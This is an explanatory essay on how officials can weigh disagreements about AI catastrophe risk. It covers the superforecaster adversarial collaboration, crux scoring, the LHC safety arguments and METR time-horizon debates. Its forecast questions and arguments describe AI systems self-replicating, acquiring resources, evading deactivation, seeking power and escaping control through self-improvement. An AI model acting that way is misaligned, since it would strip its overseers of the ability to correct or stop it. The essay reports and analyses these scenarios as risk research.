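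Some critics blamed the tournament for the disagreement. Alexander suspected that many participants were new to the arguments about AI extinction, and that a couple of months was too short to absorb them while also working on a dozen other questions. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues quote two further criticisms from Peter McCluskey, who took part. He noticed nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning, and thought the experts' knowledge might make them only a little better than random guessers. He also admitted that he had argued his own side badly. He had spent so much time among people who took AI seriously that he had mostly forgotten that intelligent people thought it was hype, and he was "unprepared to explain" why he disagreed.

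The organisers say their experts included well-published AI researchers from leading laboratories, so McCluskey may not have met them. His point about advocacy is harder to dismiss, because if the worried participants argued poorly, the superforecasters' refusal to change their minds is weak evidence about the strength of the case for worry.

### Twenty-two people, eight weeks

The institute tried again in April and May 2023 with an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. Rosenberg and colleagues recruited 11 sceptics, nine superforecasters and two domain experts, who had all put the chance of extinction from AI below 1% in the XPT. They also recruited 11 people whom they expected to put the risk above 10%. These were AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew about AI, and several had good forecasting records. The organisers began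 looking for this concerned group by asking staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study.

Participants estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. "Existential catastrophe" meant either human extinction or a collapse that kept the world's population below one million, or its annual economic output below $1 trillion, for at least a million years.

The two camps argued in an online forum. Every two weeks, each participant also had a call with someone from the other camp, in which they summarised each other's views and looked for cruxes. The sceptics were given extra reading and three question sessions with specialists in AI risk. The sceptics spent a median of 80 hours on the project, compared with a median of 31 for the concerned group.

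During the project, the sceptics' median estimate of the risk of AI catastrophe rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. The sceptics' arguments explain little of that fall. The median participant in the concerned group, who also moved from 25% to 20%, explained that influential people were taking the risk more seriously than expected. GPT-4 had just come out, and governments had begun to respond. Six members of the concerned group lowered their estimates and none raised theirs. Three of the six cited policy responses, and only one mentioned the project's discussions.

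Five of the sceptics raised their estimates because they had changed their minds, and four lowered theirs. The lowest estimate in the group rose from one in a billion to one in a million. The median barely changed, but a thousandfold increase suggests that people don't hold such tiny estimates very firmly.

The choice of participants made agreement unlikely. The organisers picked people from the two ends of the range of opinion and left out anyone in between. At the start, the concerned group's odds of catastrophe were about 330 times the sceptics', whereas in the XPT the experts' odds of AI extinction were only about eight times the superforecasters'. The sceptics had also stayed below 1% throughout the XPT, despite months of argument. The fact that another eight weeks didn't persuade them is only modest evidence about how other superforecasters would respond.

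It is also fairly normal for adversarial collaborations to end without agreement. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports a survey of scholars who had taken part in such projects on other subjects. About 34% said beliefs had shifted, 24% said they hadn't, and 41% gave answers the researchers classed as "complicated".

*Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2025) is a peer-reviewed version of the AI study, published in *Risk Analysis*. Peer review checks the methods, but the 22 participants were hand-picked and so aren't a representative sample.

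### Did they understand each other?

Rosenberg and colleagues tested four explanations for the disagreement, starting with the critics' suggestion that the two sides hadn't engaged properly. After the project, they asked everyone for the three best arguments on each side. The sceptics said that extinction would require many things to go wrong, that killing everyone is hard, and that the case for expecting it is mostly theoretical. The concerned group listed nearly the same arguments for the sceptics' side.

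The sceptics understood the concerned group's arguments almost as well. They knew the group thought that alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend) was technically difficult and that competition might make developers careless. They could also explain instrumental convergence, the idea that gathering resources and avoiding being switched off would be useful to AI systems with very different aims.

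A reader who commented on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary noticed that the concerned group's first argument was that human survival would require many things to go right. The sceptics didn't list this argument, although it mirrors their own leading one.

The researchers themselves judged how well the summaries matched. They call the evidence against misunderstanding "moderate" in one place in their report and "strong" in another, and "moderate" seems the better description. A person can summarise an argument accurately without having worked out how much weight to give it.

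Differences in technical knowledge may also have contributed to the disagreement. When the organisers asked about the future price of computing power, one sceptic warned that the question was "completely outside of my area of expertise", and another relied on crude trends. The study can't show how much this affected the estimates of catastrophe, because nearly all the sceptics were generalists and everyone in the concerned group knew about AI. A team of AI specialists who thought the risk was tiny would have helped to separate knowledge from opinion.

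### How to score a crux

A second possible explanation is that the camps disagreed about 2100 because they expected different things by 2030. To test this, the participants and organisers came up with about 250 possible cruxes. Participants made ten-minute forecasts on 33 of them and hour-long forecasts on four questions, three of which were more careful versions of ten-minute questions. For each, they estimated how likely the event was and how likely they would consider catastrophe if it happened.

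The researchers scored each question in two ways. *Value of information* measures how much a person expects the answer to change their own estimate. If the chance of catastrophe moves from *q* to *p*, the size of the change is:

*p* × log(*p*/*q*) + (1 − *p*) × log((1 − *p*)/(1 − *q*))

The base-ten logarithms give changes among small probabilities more weight than subtracting the probabilities would. The value of information is the average size of the change across the possible answers, weighted by how likely the person thinks each answer is.

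In the researchers' example, Alice thinks there is a 20% chance of catastrophe. She also sees a 35% chance that by 2030 AI will copy itself and avoid being shut down. If it does, she will raise her estimate to 28%, and if it doesn't, she will lower it to 15.7%. The formula gives 0.0080 for the rise and 0.0027 for the fall, so the value of information is:

0.35 × 0.0080 + 0.65 × 0.0027 ≈ 0.0045

The highest possible score for Alice is 0.217, for a question whose answer would settle whether the catastrophe was going to happen. Her crux scores about 2% of that, which is typical of the questions that ranked highest for the concerned group.

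*Value of discrimination* measures how much closer two people's probabilities would be, on average, if they learned the answer to a question. It compares their present disagreement with the disagreement expected once they know the answer. Disagreement here equals the gap between their probabilities multiplied by the gap between the logarithms of their odds.

The best crux on this measure was whether METR or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI models could copy themselves, acquire resources and evade deactivation outside the laboratory. The median result came from a sceptic and a concerned participant whom the study calls Blake and Yael.

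| | Blake's chance of catastrophe | Yael's chance of catastrophe | Gap | Disagreement score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the answer | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 points | 0.493 |
| If the answer is yes | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 points | 0.696 |
| If the answer is no | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 points | 0.401 |

Blake thought a "yes" was 15% likely and Yael thought it was 31.5% likely, which the researchers combined into 22%. Using that figure, the expected disagreement score after the answer is about 0.466, 5.35% lower than before. The expected gap shrinks from 22.7 to about 21.7 percentage points.

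Even this small convergence would come almost entirely from Yael, because Blake's estimate hardly moves. If METR did find the dangerous abilities, the two would end up further apart, because Yael would become much more worried and Blake would not. They are expected to converge only because METR is more likely not to find those abilities, and that result would reassure Yael.

The median sceptic was more responsive than Blake and would go from 0.1% to 1% after a "yes", but gave a "yes" only a 1% chance. Arithmetic also limits how far sceptics can expect to move, because a person's present estimate has to equal the average of the estimates they expect to hold later. Someone at 0.1% therefore can't consistently think there is more than a 10% chance of ending up at 1% or above. A similar limit applies to anyone with a low estimate, whether or not the estimate is right.

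### What would each side notice?

The two camps expected similar progress in AI's abilities. They disagreed much more about how AI systems and governments would behave.

| Event by 2030 | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| AI reliably writes more than 10,000 lines of code without bugs | 70% | 65% |
| AI is responsible for solving one of a list of famous mathematics problems | 20% | 10% |
| METR or a similar group finds that AI can replicate, gain resources and evade deactivation | 1% | 25% |
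| Developers try to disable an expensive AI system after it seeks power | 5% | 30% |
| The US government requires testing before AI systems are deployed | 10% | 80% |

The sceptics were more optimistic about AI's progress in mathematics, but neither side thought that an AI solving such a problem would change its view of catastrophe much. Faster American economic growth and compulsory testing of AI systems had no value as cruxes for the median member of either camp. Next year's test scores are unlikely to settle the argument about extinction.

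Participants sometimes read the same event in opposite ways. The concerned group saw a 43% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in a single year by 2070, while the sceptics saw a 2% chance. Ten of the 22 participants said such growth would make them more worried about catastrophe, eight said less worried, and four said it would make no difference. Some thought it would show that people could control powerful AI, and others that AI had become powerful enough to be dangerous.

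For both the sceptics and the concerned group, the most informative question about the years to 2030 was whether people like themselves would change their minds. The median sceptic's estimate would rise to 1% if the median superforecaster from the XPT came to see at least a 5% risk of AI extinction. The concerned group's median would fall to 6% if at least three of five named alignment researchers halved their own estimates, and would rise to about 32% if they didn't. Seven of the nine sceptics who answered the question about alignment researchers said those researchers' views would make no difference to them. Learning whether the researchers had halved their estimates would therefore be expected to widen the disagreement, by about 10% for the median pair.

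Rosenberg and colleagues think the participants weren't simply planning to follow the crowd, since if people whose reasoning you trust change their minds, they have probably seen something that would convince you too. But relying on each other this way makes each camp's agreement weaker evidence. If ten superforecasters are watching one another for signs of alarm, an official should count their calm as fewer than ten independent opinions.

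These scores are rough. Participants answered two nearly identical questions about whether the United States would adopt a list of AI policies, spending ten minutes on one and an hour on the other. The sceptics' median rose from 15% on the ten-minute version to 50% on the hour-long version, even though the longer version required more of the policies. The concerned group's median fell from 65% to 36%. That group also estimated in ten minutes that a pair of escalating AI disasters would raise its forecast of catastrophe to 37%, but its estimate was 17% after an hour's thought.

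People may also be poor at predicting what will change their minds. Few in the concerned group expected new policies to affect their estimates much, yet governments' growing interest in AI was the most common reason they gave for lowering them. Better questions might close more than 5% of the gap. The existing questions are also open to interpretation. One sceptic pointed out that the answer to whether an AI had passed METR's test might be "Yes, but only barely".

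### Agreement over a thousand years

The third explanation was that the camps expected different things in the more distant future, but the researchers found a good deal of agreement. The sceptics gave a 90% chance, and the concerned group 88%, that by 2100 AI would exceed human mental performance in more than 95% of economically relevant fields.

The two groups' forecasts were also closer when the researchers asked about less extreme harms and longer periods. In this table, "severe harm" means that AI causes extinction, halves the human population or makes average well-being very low.

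| Outcome | Sceptics | Concerned | How many times higher the concerned group's odds are |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe by 2100 | 0.12% | 20% | 208 |
| AI kills more than 60% of people within five years, before 2100 | 1% | 32% | 47 |
| Severe harm by 2100 | 7.6% | 35% | 6.5 |
| Severe harm within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% | 1.6 |

Widening the definition of harm produces most of the convergence, even before the forecast period is extended. This may be the study's most useful result for officials. Superforecasters put the risk of extinction or permanent collapse by a particular date at about 0.1%, but they saw roughly a 1 in 13 chance that AI would do severe harm within the lifetime of today's children. One of them wrote, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk." An official who heard only the 0.1% figure could easily conclude that superforecasters expected AI to be safe.

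The camps differed most over speed. The researchers asked when AI would replace humans as the main force deciding what happens in the world. The concerned group's median answer was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. Three of the 11 sceptics answered "never".

The sceptics expected AI to surpass people at nearly all mental work by 2100, but they expected people to stay in charge for another 350 years because they thought the remaining few per cent of tasks might be important ones. They also thought that robots would probably improve more slowly than software, and that an AI would need physical power to take control of physical resources. People might also build powerful AI and decide not to use it widely. The sceptics gave this a 20% chance of happening by 2100, while the concerned group gave it 4%.

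The concerned group replied that an AI could act through people and computer networks without robots. Once an AI matched human researchers, it could speed up the development of its successors, so the period between useful AI and uncontrollable AI might be short.

The two groups also disagreed about how likely an AI would be to have a reason to kill everyone. The concerned group gave a 12% chance that AI would deliberately cause human extinction by 2100, and the sceptics gave 0.02%. Several sceptics argued that only a small share of the goals an AI might have would give it such a reason. The concerned group answered that almost any ambitious goal would, because people might try to switch the AI off and because they use resources it could use.

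### Slow change or a new species?

The last explanation was that the camps disagreed about more than AI. The sceptics tended to start from the view that the world usually changes slowly and that theories about the future are seldom right. The concerned group started from the fact that many large mammals died out as humans, a more intelligent species, spread across the continents. Both camps agreed that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, but the sceptics applied this to the claim that humanity would soon come to an end, and the concerned group applied it to the claim that humanity would survive alongside something much cleverer than itself.

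The starting point has a large effect when an argument has many steps. Suppose a catastrophe requires five things to happen in turn. Someone who gives each a 25% chance, assuming the earlier ones have happened, will put the overall risk at about 0.1%, while someone who gives each a 75% chance will put it at about 24%. These are almost exactly the two camps' initial medians, even though the two people disagree at each step only about whether something is fairly likely or fairly unlikely.

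This would also help explain why the cruxes did so little to narrow the disagreement. If the first of the five things happens, one person's estimate rises to 0.4% and the other's to 32%. Both have responded correctly to the same news, but the gap between them in percentage points has grown.

Teshi, a participant in the study, noticed that the sceptics multiplied the probabilities of the steps needed for extinction, while the concerned group did the same for survival. If survival requires five things to go right and each has a 75% chance, humanity has only a 24% chance of surviving. People can reach either conclusion by choosing which outcome to treat as the default and which to break into steps. Splitting an argument into more steps also tends to make its conclusion look less likely, unless people raise the probability of each step to match.

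### A long argument or a default?

The sceptics in the study may have been right to distrust a long argument. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary reasoned that long, complicated arguments about the future are usually wrong, so when one fails to persuade intelligent people with good forecasting records, that is a strong sign that it isn't good enough. The reader added that people who work on AI safety have a personal stake in the answer, since they would be among the most important people in history if they were right, while a superforecaster would lose little by moving from 0.1% to 2%.

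The other possible explanation is that the sceptics assumed continuity by default. Superforecasters earned their reputations in short-run tournaments, where it is usually right to assume that things will go on much as before and forecasters get little practice at recognising when that assumption will fail. Another reader pointed out that anyone who predicts a break with history has to explain how it will happen, while someone who predicts continuity can point to the past. The concerned group may therefore have relied on theory because of the position it was defending, and its arguments would look longer even if they were correct.

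Some of the concerned participants denied that their argument was long. One reduced it to the claim that people are trying to build something powerful enough to kill everyone, are making progress, and don't know how to control what it would want.

The sceptics' other forecasts count against the idea that they answered without thinking. People answering by reflex would not have given a 90% chance of AI that surpasses people at most mental work, or a 30% chance of severe harm. The median sceptic would also have become ten times more worried after a single finding by METR, whereas a reflexive answer would not change with the evidence.

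But multiplying the probabilities of the steps can make a risk look too small. Suppose someone who is unsure which camp understands AI better gives a 25% chance to the view that each of the five steps is 90% likely, and a 75% chance to the view that each is about 3% likely. Averaged over the two views, each step has about a 25% chance. Multiplying five of these averages gives 0.1%, but the correct figure is about 15%, because if the first step happens, the worrying view is probably right and the other steps will probably follow. A sceptic can avoid this mistake by estimating the probability of each step on the assumption that the earlier ones have happened. An official who hears that "many things would have to go wrong" can ask whether the speaker estimated the steps this way.

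Taken at face value, the sceptics' median forecasts imply that METR would make its alarming finding by 2030 in only about a tenth of the futures in which AI eventually destroys humanity. This is reasonable if any catastrophe would come late in the century. But it also means that the sceptics would probably have given much the same estimate in 2023 whether or not the long-run danger was real, because they were waiting for demonstrations they didn't expect to see for decades. Their reassurance was therefore weak evidence against a danger that gives little early warning, with a likelihood ratio not far below 1, but better evidence against dangers that would already have been visible.

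The concerned group does no better on this test. Its main arguments about goals and intelligence would have been available in 2023 whether or not AI was going to turn out to be dangerous. The group's median participant would also have stayed at about 23% if seven more years had passed without the finding from METR. The arguments are still some evidence of danger if critics would probably have exposed any flaw in them by now. The sceptics spent 80 hours looking and came away doubting this whole way of reasoning, but they found no specific flaw that the concerned group accepted.

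One reader asked whether the concerned group trusts multi-step arguments on other subjects or only about AI, a question Rosenberg and colleagues name for future research. The answer would help to choose between the two readings. If the group trusts such arguments only about AI, attachment to the conclusion becomes a more likely explanation. It would also help to know whether the sceptics are equally dismissive of theory when it is comforting.

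### What can an official take from a stalemate?

An official can't get a reliable single number by averaging the two final medians, because the result depends on the method. The arithmetic mean is about 10%, but the geometric mean of the odds, which the researchers used to combine forecasts of the cruxes, gives 1.7%. Neither method is obviously wrong, and their estimates differ about sixfold.

The official can learn more from the points on which the camps agreed. People chosen for their scepticism accepted that AI would probably surpass humans at most mental work this century and might well do severe harm eventually. These views go against the sceptics' general argument, so they are more credible coming from them than from the concerned group.

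The disagreement may also matter less to a decision than its size suggests. One sceptic saw no reason for governments to respond differently to a 1% and a 25% chance of losing 60% of humanity, because both were far too high. That is true of cheap precautions, which are worth taking at either probability, but less true of a policy that would cost a large part of the economy, because an official would need to know which camp was closer to the truth before adopting it.

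Most of the study's questions will have answers by the end of 2030, and those answers will show which camp forecast the intervening years better. Rosenberg and colleagues leave open how much that should count in favour of that camp's view of 2100. If the five-step example fairly represents the disagreement, accuracy on the early steps should count for something, but the more accurate camp could still be wrong about the later ones.

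## Does the stated reason support the reassurance?

An official who can't tell which group of experts is right can still examine the reasons they give. Other people can check a reason without trusting the person who offers it, which matters when that person has an interest in the answer. Physicists at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, had such an interest in 2008, when they were about to switch on the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), a machine that makes protons collide at very high energies. Some people feared that it would create a microscopic black hole that would swallow the Earth. CERN asked five physicists to review the danger, four of whom worked there.

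Their reassurance was still worth a great deal because of the argument behind it. *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (Ellis, Giudice and colleagues, 2008) points out that equivalent collisions have occurred naturally for billions of years. Cosmic rays, which are fast particles from space, constantly strike the Earth, and about 250,000 of them a second collide with at least as much energy as protons in the LHC. That makes more than 3 × 10²² such collisions since the planet formed, while each of the LHC's two largest detectors expected about 10¹⁷. The Earth has therefore survived the equivalent of about a hundred thousand LHC programmes, and the Sun, with 10,000 times the surface area, has survived about a billion.

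The physicists discussed a weakness in this comparison. A black hole made by a cosmic ray would travel so fast that it might pass straight through the Earth, while one made in the LHC might be slow enough to stay. They replied that most black holes made by cosmic rays would carry an electric charge, so the Earth or the Sun would stop them. Neutral ones might escape from the Earth, but white dwarfs and neutron stars are dense enough to stop them. If these black holes could grow quickly, they would have destroyed such stars long ago, but astronomers can still see white dwarfs and neutron stars. The physicists also expected any black hole made in the LHC to evaporate almost at once, through a process called Hawking radiation. No experiment has detected this process, but the argument from the stars doesn't depend on it.

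### When the argument itself might be wrong

Michelangelo Mangano, one of the five reviewers, once spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰ in a talk at Oxford, according to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017). No human argument is reliable enough to justify such a number. As Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, explain, an expert who calculates a risk is really giving the risk on the assumption that the calculation is sound. The full probability is:

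P(X) = P(X|A) P(A) + P(X|¬A) P(¬A)

Here X is the catastrophe, A means the argument is sound, ¬A means it is flawed, and the vertical bar means "given that". Suppose a report puts the risk at one in a billion, but a reader thinks there is a one in a thousand chance that the argument is flawed and, if it is, a one in a thousand chance of catastrophe. The first term is about one in a billion and the second is one in a million. The total is about a thousand times the risk in the report, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed.

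Serious scientists have made such mistakes when the stakes were high. In 1954 the designers of an American nuclear bomb expected an explosion of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because they had ignored a reaction involving one form of lithium. The fallout killed a Japanese fisherman.

Physicists also missed a flaw in the safety case for RHIC, an earlier American collider. A *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC* had cited the Moon's survival through billions of years of cosmic-ray strikes. An influential related analysis put the risk from one kind of exotic matter below two in a billion per year of operation. Ord and colleagues count around 30 steps in that analysis. If each step had a one in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%, more than a million times the calculated risk. Sceptics' distrust of long arguments for catastrophe should therefore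 extend, to some degree, to long arguments for safety.

When the collider had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed a flaw in the argument that it was safe. The argument relied on the Earth's survival, which is weaker evidence than it looks because nobody would be left to observe a planet that had been destroyed. They allowed for this and calculated a risk below one in a trillion per year. The conclusion held up, but none of the experts who had approved the original argument had spotted the problem.

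Separate arguments for the same conclusion reduce the risk of error. If three arguments each have a one in 100 chance of being flawed, and their flaws are unrelated, the chance that all three are flawed is one in a million. The LHC physicists came closer to this independence than most experts can, because their arguments about evaporation, electric charge and dense stars rely on partly different physics.

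Ord and colleagues note that their correction makes little difference when the calculated risk is fairly high. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) adds that people's estimates of the probability of an AI disaster are far from tiny. But arguments about AI are much more likely to be flawed than arguments about particle physics, so the correction can still be large. Suppose an expert's argument puts the risk of an AI catastrophe at 0.1%. An official thinks there is a 20% chance that the argument is flawed, and would put the risk at 5% if it is. The formula then gives a risk of about 1.1%, eleven times the expert's figure.

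The same doubts would lower an estimate of 10% only to 9%, but an estimate of 99% to about 80%. Extreme alarm therefore needs as strong an argument as extreme reassurance. An official who finds a flaw in either kind of argument is left with what they would have believed without it, so a flaw in a safety argument is not in itself evidence of danger.

### Three questions to ask about a reason

The collider argument is persuasive because the physicists had good answers to three questions, which an official can put to any expert:

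- At which step would the harm fail to happen?
- What does the expert expect to see that worried people don't?
- Would the same reason have given false comfort in the past?

The physicists said that any black hole would evaporate, and that if it didn't, it would grow too slowly to matter. If this was right, astronomers should find plenty of very old, dense stars, which would be scarce if the fears were justified.

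The question about the past is harder for policymakers. "Nature has already tried this" is a good reason only if the old case is close enough to the new one. Britain's working party on BSE relied on a comparison with scrapie, which failed because BSE differed in a way that mattered. The collider physicists also relied on a natural experiment, but they looked for the most important difference, the speed of the black holes, and found stars where it made no difference.

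Someone who raises an alarm should be able to answer similar questions, starting with how the harm would happen. Critics objected that Ord and colleagues' reasoning would forbid even dropping a pencil, since nobody can prove that this won't destroy the world. Ord and colleagues replied that unless there is a plausible way for dropping the pencil to destroy the world, *not* dropping it seems just as likely to do so, and the two fears cancel out.

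### "More than 25 years"

In September 2016 Oren Etzioni, who then ran the Allen Institute for AI, wrote an article for *MIT Technology Review* headlined "No, the Experts Don't Think Superintelligent AI Is a Threat to Humanity". He was replying to Bostrom, who had warned in *Superintelligence* that AI far more capable than people might destroy them. Etzioni had asked 193 fellows of a leading society of AI researchers when they thought superintelligence would arrive, and 80 answered.

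| When will we achieve superintelligence? | Share | Number of people |
|---|---|---|
| In the next 10 years | 0% | 0 |
| In the next 10 to 25 years | 7.5% | 6 |
| In more than 25 years | 67.5% | 54 |
| Never | 25% | 20 |

Etzioni concluded that 92.5% of the researchers surveyed saw superintelligence as beyond the foreseeable horizon. In November the political scientist Allan Dafoe and the computer scientist Stuart Russell replied in the same magazine that they were worried, and that a danger isn't safe just because it is far off. The survey had asked the researchers when superintelligence would come, not whether it would be dangerous.

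In Etzioni's survey, only the 20 people who answered that superintelligence would "never" arrive gave an answer that rules out harm, because an AI that nobody can build can't hurt anyone. The other 60 expected it to arrive eventually, and their answers contain no information about what would happen then. "More than 25 years" could justify waiting if an official also knew that the necessary precautions would take much less than 25 years to develop, but the survey didn't cover how long they would take.

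The answers also didn't separate worried researchers from calm ones. Bostrom had written that his argument didn't depend on a breakthrough being close. In an earlier survey he ran with Vincent Müller, the median researcher gave human-level AI an even chance of arriving by about 2040, and most expected superintelligence to take longer. Someone who shared that forecast and Bostrom's fears would also have chosen "more than 25 years".

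Experts have a mixed record when they say a technology is far off. In a speech in September 1933, the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed getting useful power from atoms as "moonshine". The next day Leo Szilard, who had read about the speech, thought of the nuclear chain reaction. But many other technologies that experts called distant have stayed distant, including fusion power. AI researchers have often predicted that advances would come later than they did, though it was reasonable that none of these fellows expected superintelligence by 2026.

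### AI as a normal technology

The most developed recent case for calm is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), written by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor and published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They compare AI with electricity and the internet, and think it will take decades to transform society even if AI itself improves quickly. After a method is invented, companies have to turn it into products, people have to learn to use them, and organisations and laws have to change. Each stage limits how fast AI can spread, and better AI doesn't remove the limits at the later stages. Air traffic control, for example, still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology, although the drawbacks of the delay are obvious.

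Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI does harm when people deploy it, so governments and companies have many chances to intervene between a laboratory discovery and its effects on the world. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they also argue that people can control AI systems without first solving alignment, and that this doesn't look especially hard. They stress that the economic argument and the safety argument barely overlap, so a reader can accept one and reject the other. Someone who tells an official that AI is safe because businesses are slow to adopt it is conflating the two.

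They have made several predictions, some in the essay and some since. The right-hand column suggests what would count against each.

| Prediction | Evidence against it |
|---|---|
| AI's transformative effects on the economy and society will take decades | Unprecedented growth or job losses within a few years |
| The world of 2027 will look much like the world of 2025 | Changes on the scale of those in the *AI 2027* scenario |
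| AI won't do meaningfully better than trained teams of people at forecasting events such as elections | An AI system with clearly better Brier scores than such a team on the same questions |
| AI won't do meaningfully better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests | Controlled experiments in which it does |
| Automating every task in most office jobs won't cause a sudden break | A sudden jump in output once companies automate all the tasks |
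| People can control AI without solving alignment and without scientific breakthroughs | AI systems that keep evading well-designed controls |

Several of these predictions differ sharply from what people worried about AI expect. The second conflicts with the view that AI will rapidly surpass human abilities in 2027, and we will know which is right by the end of that year. The prediction about forecasting is even easier to check, because researchers can give AI systems and people the same questions.

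The evidence from software, where AI has advanced furthest, is encouraging for Narayanan and Kapoor. Commenting on an Anthropic chart of how much research AI now does, Narayanan recalls that many people expected output to explode and engineers to become obsolete once AI wrote nearly all the code. Many companies have since roughly reached that point. They still employ engineers, they release software only moderately faster, and it is unclear how much users have gained. This evidence covers one industry over about a year, but it is useful because the two sides expected different results.

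Other parts of the argument are harder to test. Narayanan and Kapoor write that neither a breakthrough tomorrow nor a disappointing new model should change how anyone judges their view. This is consistent, because their theory is about AI's effects and not its abilities, but an official then has to watch adoption and control to learn whether they are right. *AI as Normal Technology* also describes what they consider the median outcome, without probabilities. Many worried people would agree about the median. The typical AI expert in the XPT gave a 12% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 and so also thought that the most likely result was no catastrophe. An accurate description of the median can therefore leave out the risk that an official most needs to know about.

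The two admit that if they are wrong, they are more likely to be "wrong wholesale than slightly wrong". This matters for the flawed-argument formula because it suggests the risk could be much higher if their argument fails.

Slow adoption is a better reason for calm about harms that require millions of users than about harms that require only one. It would have been a good reason for calm about the economic effects of electricity, but a poor one for nuclear weapons, which needed only one government to adopt them and destroyed two cities less than seven years after scientists discovered fission. Dan Williams, a philosopher who broadly shares the sceptics' views, notes in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (2026) that AI systems found thousands of unknown weaknesses in widely used software this year. A criminal could exploit such weaknesses without waiting for hospitals and banks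 to reorganise around AI.

The critical essay *ai is not normal technology* argues more generally that AI's effects may well arrive gradually at first, but that this doesn't show AI will keep behaving like earlier technologies. Narayanan now accepts one version of this point. In the 2025 guide, he and Kapoor wrote that their framework would hold even if AI began to improve itself. But in *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) says it holds "unless and until" there is a break with the past, for instance through recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. He isn't very worried about this, and expects people to remain essential for work that is hard to define as a task. But he thinks a self-improvement loop with no people in it could end human control, and that governments would do better to regulate such loops than to limit computing power. An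 official can use this reassurance more safely than most, because Narayanan has said when it would no longer apply.

### How long can AI work on its own?

If self-improvement is the main exception, it matters how much AI research AI systems can do. Two analyses published a day apart in November 2026 seem to give very different answers. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, METR's Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found that models' time horizons on mostly software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months. On a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers, the best public models had horizons of up to 27 hours at a 50% success rate.

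The technology writer Ramez Naam thinks people draw the wrong conclusion from such figures. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations from benchmarks with data from OpenAI and Google on the work their own staff give to AI. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons for the companies' models were 33 times as long as the one OpenAI observed and 41 times as long as Google's. For the best models available on September 1, the extrapolated horizon was 26.7 hours, which is 133 times OpenAI's figure of about 12 minutes and 177 times Google's of about 9 minutes.

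Naam says where the feared sequence of events would stall. Benchmarks mostly contain tasks that a computer can mark, and real research is messier, so an AI that excels at benchmarks may still be unable to take over research. METR's results support this. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and its staff judged none of the evaluations useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Kapoor welcomed these more open-ended tests and said the results didn't surprise him.

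Errors in METR's measurements could explain only a little of the gap. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to do each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The horizons were less certain, and one kind of systematic error could make them 2.3 times too long or too short. But that is much smaller than the 33-fold gap, and counting people's failed attempts would raise METR's horizons by 28–47%, widening the gap.

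The choice of success rate explains more of the 133-fold gap. Naam's 26.7 hours is extrapolated for an 80% success rate, while METR measured its similar figure of 27 hours at 50%. METR's figure for 80% would be shorter, so some of the gap comes from the extrapolation and not from METR's tests. The gap is also much smaller at 50%. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, OpenAI estimated that in October its agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. That suggests a 50% horizon of roughly that length, so METR's longest horizon is about ten times as long.

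Critics have suggested to Naam that some of the tasks in the company data may be impossible, which would affect the 80% horizon most. Suppose a model has a 50% horizon of 10 hours and an 80% horizon of 2 hours on feasible tasks, but 15% of the tasks it is given are impossible, perhaps because a file is missing. To succeed at 80% of all the tasks, it would have to complete about 94% of the feasible ones. On the kind of curve METR uses, its 80% horizon would fall to 24 minutes, but its 50% horizon would fall only to about 6.6 hours. The company figures are still meaningful, because missing files are part of real work and a good researcher would often find a way round them. But a model with a 12-minute horizon could still complete many much longer tasks.

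How reassuring Naam's finding is depends mostly on whether the gap is growing. If real-work horizons stayed at one thirty-third of the extrapolated ones, they would be five doublings behind, a delay of about 18 months at 3.6 months per doubling. Naam says the gap is growing, because OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations implied. A growing gap is the prediction that most clearly separates Naam from people who expect AI to automate research soon, but so far it rests on four months of data from one company.

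OpenAI's other figures seem to show faster progress. Its agents' success rate on the two-to-four-hour tasks doubled from 23% in March to 46% in October. Staff may also give harder tasks to better models, which would hide some of the improvement. Anthropic might be further ahead, as another of Naam's critics suggests, but it hasn't published comparable data. Naam reasonably calls on it to do so.

Naam's argument that test scores exaggerate what AI can do in a job has held up better than the similar argument that AI progress is levelling off. Hinton's mistake about radiologists supports Naam's point. In February 2026, according to FAI's *Empiricists vs. Extrapolators* (2026), researchers at the University of Pennsylvania argued that METR's rising curve was about to flatten. The same day, OpenAI and Anthropic released models that stayed on the trend. One day's releases couldn't settle whether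 the researchers were right, but nine months later METR's curve still hadn't flattened. An expert who says "progress is slower than the charts suggest" may be making either argument, so an official should ask which.

Williams argues that the best sceptical arguments are about how fast and how far AI will change things, not the direction of change. Naam's argument fits that description because it is a good reason to expect AI to take longer to replace research teams than the charts imply, but it doesn't show that AI never will.

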